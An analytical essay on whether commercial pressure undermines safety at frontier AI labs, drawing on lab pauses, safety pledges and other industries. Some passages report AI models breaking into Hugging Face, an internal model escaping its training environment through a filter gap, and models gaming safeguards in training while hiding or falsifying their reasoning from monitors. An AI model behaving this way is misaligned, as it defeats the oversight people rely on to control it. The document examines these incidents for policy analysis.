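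This is unlikely to happen without a law. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for any one claim. Trout therefore wants to require frontier labs to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would stop labs from meeting this requirement by setting up their own insurers. Trout's employer could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although it didn't fund the research. Trout acknowledges that no insurance could pay out after human extinction, and doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If that hunch is right, financial penalties may do little to slow the founders who most want to win.

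### Rare disasters and people who aren't customers

Trout divides accidents by how often they happen and whether they hurt customers or other people. The market's reward for preventing accidents varies widely across these categories.

| Accident | Trout's example | Main reason for a lab to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, hurts customers | A chatbot gives a user faulty advice | Users notice and can switch |
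| Frequent, hurts outsiders | A model reproduces copyrighted text | Owners can sue |
| Catastrophic, hurts customers | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a core technology platform | Large buyers care, but can't easily judge the risk in advance |
| Catastrophic, hurts outsiders | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Possible lawsuits and damage to the whole industry's reputation |

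Even customers who care about disasters can't learn much about a lab's safety from its record. A lab with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, and a lab that is ten times safer has a 99.5% chance. The two records will usually look the same, so the safer lab can't charge more for its safety unless somebody trustworthy inspects both labs.

Research into preventing disasters is also expensive at the start and easy for rivals to copy. The lab that pays for it gets only part of the benefit, so Trout expects labs to do too little of it. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. That fits the argument, but the survey measured opinions, not what labs spend.

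Defenders and critics of the profit motive largely agree that companies can make money by reducing hallucinations while neglecting the harm to outsiders that the externality argument is about. A lab could spend more on safety every year and still cut the tests its customers would never ask about.

### How customers and investors have reacted

The clearest recent case of customers punishing a frontier lab had little to do with safety. OpenAI's sales stalled a few months after its models broke into Hugging Face, but reports attributed the stall to GPT-6.2 and stronger rivals.

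Anthropic's dispute with the US government is closer to a test of whether markets reward safety, because the company refused to relax its limits on military use. *Two Anthropics* describes the contracting dispute and court fight that followed as a downside of enforcing safety limits. A very large customer penalized a lab for keeping a safeguard. But the dispute was about military use of AI, so it is weak evidence of how businesses would react if a lab spent another month testing a model.

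Anthropic takes in more revenue than OpenAI, so a reputation for caution doesn't prevent a lab from selling. But customers may have chosen Claude because it is good at programming, and might have done so whatever Anthropic said about safety.

Disclosure could make investors reward safety too. Investors who know a lab is reckless should pay less for its shares, making it more expensive for the lab to raise money. Anthropic's listing documents disclosed break-ins by its own models and the possibility of a catastrophe, yet the shares opened 34% above the listing price. The disclosures evidently didn't deter buyers, but buyers might have paid more without them.

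Share prices are a poor guide for now to whether markets reward safety. OpenAI is private, and Anthropic's shares have traded for only about two weeks. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have large businesses besides AI, so even a serious failure at one of their labs might be hard to see in the share price. A better test will come when a listed lab has an accident that does not harm its product. If the price falls only when customers or regulators threaten to act, investors are responding to the cost to the company rather than the harm itself.

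### Are safety warnings good for business?

Some critics suspect that the leading labs talk about danger because it helps them sell AI or keep rivals out. When a lab warns that its model is dangerously capable, it also advertises the model's abilities. Strict rules could also suit large labs, which can afford compliance more easily than small competitors can.

The suspicion grew in September 2026, when Amodei called for leading labs to slow down and Musk and Altman supported him. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) said the executives wanted to maintain market dominance, noting that their companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and China's labs would benefit if people dismissed the warnings, but the charge has also come from outside China. *AI safety legislation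 has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) similarly argues that the big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial advantage.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, disagrees in an essay that Roots of Progress lists as *AI safety warnings are not marketing hype*. There is good evidence that the fear, at least, came before the marketing. OpenAI's founders worried about dangerous AI in private emails years before they had anything to sell. Researchers who don't run any of these labs, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also warn that AI could threaten human survival.

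A lab can profit even from a sincere warning, so it helps to look at which rules the lab supports. Limits on downloadable models would mostly hurt its competitors. Requiring a month of outside testing before every launch would cost the lab itself a great deal of money, so its support for that rule would be much harder to explain as self-interest.

Companies that play down the danger have commercial interests too. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies urged American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells the chips that run those models, so it stands to gain if more companies use them.

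## Whether companies can slow down while rivals keep selling

A lab that calls for industry-wide rules loses no revenue until the rules take effect, but a lab that slows down alone may start losing customers within weeks. A lab's own promises and pauses are therefore a better test of how much commercial pressure constrains it than its calls for regulation. If labs always put profit first, none should give up much money for safety while its rivals keep selling. A pause would count against that claim only if it were expensive, because a company that cared only about money might still stop for two weeks to avoid a scandal.

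### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

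OpenAI worded the clause in terms of risk and didn't mention sales. Its safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, but a safeguard that prevents a little harm is still worth having if it has no drawbacks. The clause therefore makes sense only if safeguards have drawbacks for OpenAI, such as annoying customers with refusals or delaying a launch by weeks. A charity that wanted many people to use its model would face some of the same drawbacks, though it wouldn't mind the lost income.

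Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a promise to delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Otherwise it promised to at least match its competitors' safety efforts, but not to pause.

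Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. The revised policy rests on a similar argument. If careful developers pause and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developers lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is the "better us than them" argument again, made without reference to income. But a lab that fell behind would also lose investors, so the same policy would suit a company worried about money.

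In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that companies were retreating from their safety pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic both tied their revisions to what rivals might do. This is good evidence that competition limits what a lab will promise, whatever the labs are competing for.

Conditional promises can still be useful if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, each firm will stop as long as the other does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised that. OpenAI kept the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival was careless, and Anthropic agreed to slow down if it was ahead. Under either document, a rival that paused would have no assurance that the lab would pause too.

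### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It suspended its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

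OpenAI had two reasons for the pause. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which caught OpenAI officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Tests also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development, so the pause was roughly what the company had promised to do.

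The pause came at a difficult time for OpenAI's business. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI wasn't catching up. On the commercial-pressure view, a lab in that position should have been in a particular hurry.

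But OpenAI didn't give up any immediate sales. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI launched Astra that autumn. If the suspended run delayed a model due the following year, the company lost some later income, but nobody outside it can estimate how much.

The monitoring may end up costing more than the pause. OpenAI introduced a system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity during training and testing of its stronger models. 刘 reports that it adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Marx's argument fits lasting expenses like this one best, so a better test than the two-week pause will be whether OpenAI is still paying for the full system in two years.

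Even a purely commercial company might have done the same after the break-in. Another break-in could bring lawsuits, new laws and nervous customers, and by August everyone in the industry knew what OpenAI's models had done. Some suspicious readers of Altman's announcement pointed out that outsiders couldn't check whether the safety work was finished, and that a lab could blame safety for a training run that was going badly. Nothing in the public record rules this out, but OpenAI did have a serious incident to respond to, which is enough to explain its decision.

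OpenAI had to stop again a month later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the internet address filter. The kill switch failed, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. The second pause is further evidence that a lab short of growth will accept delays after an accident. It also suggests that the August precautions weren't good enough and that OpenAI may have resumed work too soon.

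### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also thought that in 6 to 12 months, a group of models as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face but more capable could take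 over computers across the whole internet. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic would take only one of the essay's three steps alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. The other two were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Some of the coordination among companies would need the government's help to be legal. Amodei wrote that such a strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He evidently thinks a company that slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage.

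Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the big labs but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. Altman's and Musk's responses are hardly evidence about the profit motive, because neither man had to give anything up to agree with an essay.

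Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the race worse, but objects to letting him decide what to do about it. At the time, Anthropic was ahead, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If every lab slowed by the same amount, the leader would probably stay ahead, so Amodei's proposal fit his stated fears but also served his company's interests. The proposal could still be right, but Anthropic's support for a joint slowdown is much weaker evidence than a delay of its own would be.

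### What Anthropic's delay cost

On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. That is about 2% of its employees, though they are probably among the hardest to replace.

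Everything Anthropic already sold stayed on sale. Its smaller-scale research continued too, and it could still improve the models it had already pretrained.

No public estimate of the cost exists, but the earlier illustration gives a rough one. In it, a new model that raised sales by 10% brought in about $130 million a week, so launching it six weeks late would cost about $780 million. If the model raised sales by 50%, about as much as revenue grew in the whole third quarter, the delay would cost about $3.9 billion. Even that is less than 2% of the roughly $228 billion that Anthropic had after its listing.

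The true cost could be higher, because sales may have grown by the time the model was due. It could also be close to zero if the engineers make up the lost time. Idle computers would add to the cost. Anthropic has committed to spend about $1.3 billion a week on computing power over the next year, or $8 billion over six weeks, but it can use most of that power to serve customers and run other experiments.

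Losing ground to rivals might matter more than the lost revenue. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. But OpenAI had just lost weeks to accidents, so waiting in November put that lead at less risk than usual.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. The gain of just over $7 a share was worth about $1.8 billion on paper to each of the seven founders. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, if the delay did raise the share price, it is hard to argue that it sacrificed shareholders' interests.

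Some people doubted that the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post about it, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside Anthropic could settle the question by checking whether the company had a training run ready to start in November.

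The delay is weak evidence against the claim that companies always put profit first. Anthropic wasn't responding to an accident, so its choice is stronger evidence than OpenAI's, but it was rich, ahead and facing a weakened rival. OpenAI was behind and losing money, but it had just had an accident, so neither case is a good test of the claim.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

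One of Anthropic's other measures could cost more. Amodei said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic loses sales every week it holds back a finished model, and this pause has no fixed end. If the pause lasts for months while OpenAI and Google launch new models, it will be much better evidence about Anthropic's priorities than the delay in pretraining.

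### How much time the measures buy

A delay can be expensive without making anyone much safer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them when the run begins in January.

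Amodei mainly wanted the time for security and alignment, though. If six weeks were enough to fix a serious security weakness, the delay could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders can't yet judge whether six weeks were enough.

As an experiment, Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how much such waits would delay superintelligence if the labs kept to them throughout a period of rapid progress, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lifland made similar estimates for two earlier milestones.

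| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of figures aren't independent. They explain that waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

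Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the shorter wait, comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If Claude reached a dangerous level after six more generations, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days.

By these estimates, the 14-day wait slows AI more than the six-week delay does. Anthropic should also lose fewer sales from the wait, because it can still sell the new model on the first day. Lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much a precaution slows the race, even if it is a fair measure of what a company will give up.

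### Models that staff don't want to release

Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that got around safeguards to earn a higher score in training, and that hid their reasoning or wrote out a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

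Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought their bosses had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These employees know the models well, but they were predicting what their bosses would do, and none described a launch that executives had forced through over the objections of safety staff.

So far, the companies' behaviour suggests they can slow down while rivals keep selling. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Holding back a finished model is about the most expensive precaution a lab can take, since it has already paid for the training and could probably find customers. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

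The companies can still make money from a model they don't release. One idea under discussion is to keep the strongest models in-house and sell products based on them for science, mathematics and business. Staff can also use these models to build the next generation, so the race could continue in secret. Fudenberg and Koh found that such secrecy makes it harder for firms to slow down together. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged part of the problem, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

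### Lost sales or worse rivals

When lab leaders explain why they won't stop alone, they mostly talk about who would win instead. In November Amodei wrote that stopping was neither feasible nor desirable, and he gave three reasons, none of them about Anthropic's income: authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if one of its rivals does. If Anthropic stops and the rivals carry on, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 40%. Someone who believed those figures would keep going even if Anthropic were a charity. But the conclusion depends entirely on the gap between 80% and 60%, which Anthropic has an obvious reason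 to overestimate. If every lab had the same 70% chance of a good outcome, stopping wouldn't make disaster more likely.

In his September essay, Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and Quartz reports that in a January 2026 essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". The employees' statement is vaguer, because competitive pressure could mean the fear of losing customers, prestige or control of the technology. The pressure can't all be about customers, since the signatories thought countries felt it too.

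Amodei would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if the law imposed it on every American lab, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days on its own. Fear of China can't easily explain the difference, because an American law wouldn't slow Chinese labs, and the longer wait would give them more time to catch up. Caution about an untried rule might explain part of it, since Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment. The rest presumably comes from competition with OpenAI, Google and other American labs, either because Anthropic could lose customers to them or because Amodei doesn't trust them to go first.

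## Ownership and safety in other industries

Nearly all the leading labs are companies, so their records can't show how the same people would behave under a different kind of owner. Other industries offer better comparisons because reactors, nursing homes and mines have changed owners while the work stayed much the same, and researchers have counted the accidents and deaths before and after.

### Reactors that utilities sold

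Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the buyers sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to make more money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same years at reactors the utilities kept. This removes the effect of industry-wide trends.

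Hausman found no decline in safety. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also generated much more electricity after the sales, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

Hausman thinks the new owners took care because a safety problem can shut down a reactor and stop its income. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes a $20 profit on each megawatt-hour it sells, each day of shutdown costs its owner $480,000 in profit, on top of the repairs. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to lose from a shutdown.

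The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. They also didn't find the decline in safety that critics had predicted.

Both studies measure fairly small incidents, and their data can't show whether the risk of a meltdown rose or fell. Most of the sellers were also companies with shareholders. The sales therefore provide evidence about what happens when an owner has more to gain from running a plant well, but little evidence about state ownership.

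### Nursing homes that private equity bought

Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within three to seven years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,674 American nursing homes that such funds bought. The study covered 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, usually for rehabilitation after a hospital visit. About one in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

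After funds bought homes, deaths there rose by only about 2% relative to other homes. But the funds' homes had also started to admit healthier patients, which would hide any harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used how close patients lived to a fund-owned home, because patients tend to choose a home nearby and this distance appears unrelated to how ill they are. They estimated that going to a fund's home raised the chance of death by 11%, or roughly 18 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

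Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after the purchases, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The homes hired more registered nurses and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mostly among patients at lower risk.

The main weakness of the study by Gupta and colleagues is that funds choose which homes to buy, so other homes might have fared differently. The study is good evidence that a short-term owner with heavy debts can be more dangerous than an ordinary business, but it compared the funds only with other for-profit owners, so it doesn't show whether a charity would do better than either. Gupta and colleagues also cite research in which private equity increased nurse availability where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced little, so competition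 doesn't always make owners careless.

### Coal mines on the stock market

American coal mines became more dangerous when they came under the ownership of publicly traded companies. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) used records from 4,257 mines to compare the same mine before and after a listed company bought it or its owner went public. After the change, miners produced about 13% more coal per hour. Safety violations that could cause an accident but were unlikely to rose by nearly 57%, and deaths increased about fourfold relative to the sample average. The study found no increase in the most obviously dangerous violations.

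The effect occurred only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that distant shareholders can't tell bad luck from bad management, so managers who fear for their jobs push for more output and accept risks that will probably never materialise. The study's main weakness is that owners don't list or sell mines at random, though the mines showed no trend towards becoming more dangerous beforehand.

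This pattern is worrying for AI because the neglected risks were the rare ones. But Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, so they have less reason than most mine managers to fear losing their jobs after a bad quarter.

### State mines in China

In raw figures from China, state coal mines seem safer than others. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*, township and village mines accounted for 74% of coal-mining deaths in 2005 but only 36% of output. They had about five times as many deaths per ton as the state mines, which produced the rest. But the smaller mines often lacked basic equipment, and their owners had little reason to invest in safety because they had no secure long-term rights. The labour activist Han Dongfang argued that managers of state mines cared just as much about profit, and that most state mines contracted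 production out to private operators (Han, 2009).

A better study, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), covers only large state mines, so it can't compare them with private ones, but it does show how state ownership can fail. In 1998 the central government handed these mines and their safety supervision to the provinces, then took supervision back in 2001. The study compared these periods in 22 provinces. While the provinces both ran and supervised the mines, deaths rose by roughly 1.2 per million tons of coal, an increase equal to about half the average rate.

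Jia and Nie blame collusion between mine managers and officials. During those three years, death rates were about twice as high where the official in charge of safety was a native of the province, who probably had more local connections. The reform reached every province at once, so something else that happened in those years could explain part of the overall rise, but it is less likely to explain the difference between native officials and outsiders.

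Deaths also cost Chinese mine owners little before 2005. Nie and Zhao (2015), in *Financial Leverage and Employee Death*, calculate that compensation and fines for a typical number of deaths came to less than 1% of a mine's gross profit. Their data cover about 22,000 annual records from mining firms, most of them not state-owned. Firms with more debt spent less on safety and had more deaths. An increase of 10 percentage points in the debt ratio was associated with about 4% more deaths, although the link was only marginally significant when they measured deaths per employee.

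### When governments regulate governments

The most direct comparison of public and private owners comes from American environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. The sample had more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015). Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking clean-air rules. Public water utilities also broke drinking-water rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise public bodies.

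Konisky and Teodoro explain this by the different incentives that managers face. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public one has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. A fine on a public body also falls on the taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator cannot realistically close a town's only water supply. Public bodies can also appeal to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Bruenig cites as an example of government control, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered species, then got an exemption from Congress.

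The study compares different plants, so some of the gap may exist because public bodies take on harder jobs, such as supplying places no company wants to serve. It also counts violations rather than injuries. Still, it is strong evidence against assuming that an owner who doesn't seek profit will follow safety rules more closely.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber rings were supposed to form a seal. The rings stiffened in the cold, and it was far colder that morning than at any previous launch.

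Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA the evening before not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the evidence had been available. All four earlier launches at 63°F or below had damaged the rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

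The Commission also blamed the schedule. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990, and the effort left it short of spare parts and of time to train crews. NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised Congress a routine and economical shuttle, and it was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. Profit played a part at Thiokol, which the Commission said had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". The case shows that a public agency under schedule pressure can proceed despite a warning, but not that it would have done so without commercial interests.

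The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules and hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers first saw damage to the rings in 1981. They studied it and decided it was acceptable, and each safe return made further damage seem more normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She thinks schedule pressure mattered mainly because people had stopped noticing how much it affected their judgement.

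Her account explains the years before the launch better than the evening before it, when engineers objected and managers overruled them. But NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after managers had grown used to foam striking the shuttle during launch. We would expect this if the habit mattered more than the particular people.

A lab could drift in the same way. If it tests one model for only a week and nothing terrible happens, a week may become the standard for the next one. Its managers would then no longer be acting against their own judgement, so they wouldn't strictly be cutting corners, even though the testing had got worse.

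### What makes an owner careful

Whether the pursuit of profit helped or harmed safety in these cases seems to depend on how much an accident cost the owner, whether anyone could observe poor safety in time, and how strong the regulator was.

| Case | Cost of poor safety to the owner | Who could see it | Regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactors | High, through shutdowns | Inspectors | Strong and separate | No decline |
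| Private equity nursing homes | Low, since payments didn't depend on quality | Few patients used the ratings | Weak influence on care | More deaths |
| Listed American mines | Low in most years | Inspectors, but not shareholders | Weaker where inspectors were far away | More violations and deaths |
| Chinese state mines, 1998–2000 | Very low | Local officials | The province that ran the mine | More deaths |
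| Challenger | Very high | Engineers | NASA itself | Disaster |

The Challenger accident shows that having a lot to lose isn't enough on its own to keep managers careful. It stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years, but the prospect of such a loss can't restrain them if they no longer believe it will happen.

An AI accident usually costs a lab less than a shutdown costs a reactor's owner. OpenAI kept selling its existing products after its models broke into Hugging Face. A regulator with the power to suspend sales could change that. A three-week suspension would cost Anthropic about $3.9 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales, thirty times the cost of a one-week launch delay in the earlier illustration. An extra week of testing would then pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a suspension by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

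The comparison with reactors doesn't hold for the worst accidents. Dubin and Rothwell point out in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the Three Mile Island accident may have cost the reactor's owner more than it cost the public, while Chernobyl did enormous damage off-site. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, so public ownership didn't prevent that damage either. An AI disaster would probably be like Chernobyl, with most of the harm falling on people other than the owner. A regulator also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

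Poor safety is harder to observe at an AI lab than at a nuclear reactor. A reactor runs for decades, so inspectors can count its emergency shutdowns over time. Labs replace their models within months, and one model's clean record is weak evidence that the next is safe. Labs could report similar warning signs, such as escapes from test environments, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being observed.

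Regulation is the condition that governments can change most easily. When the mine safety agency moved its inspectors further away, violations rose at listed mines but not at privately held ones. Outside AI testers have less power than those inspectors because they mostly need a lab's permission to test. If a government nationalised a lab, evidence from the Chinese mines suggests that it should give the testing to a separate body. Evidence from the American utilities suggests that even a separate body might be too lenient. Whether or not the lab was nationalised, AI inspectors would lack the settled technical standards that reactor inspectors can enforce.

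The studies of reactors, nursing homes and mines are better evidence about ordinary profit-seeking than about racing, because none of the operators was in a contest where the winner might take nearly everything. A nursing home that hires more staff may earn less this year, but it doesn't lose its market forever. The case closest to a race involved a public agency, NASA, which was trying to meet its flight schedule and keep Ariane from taking its customers.
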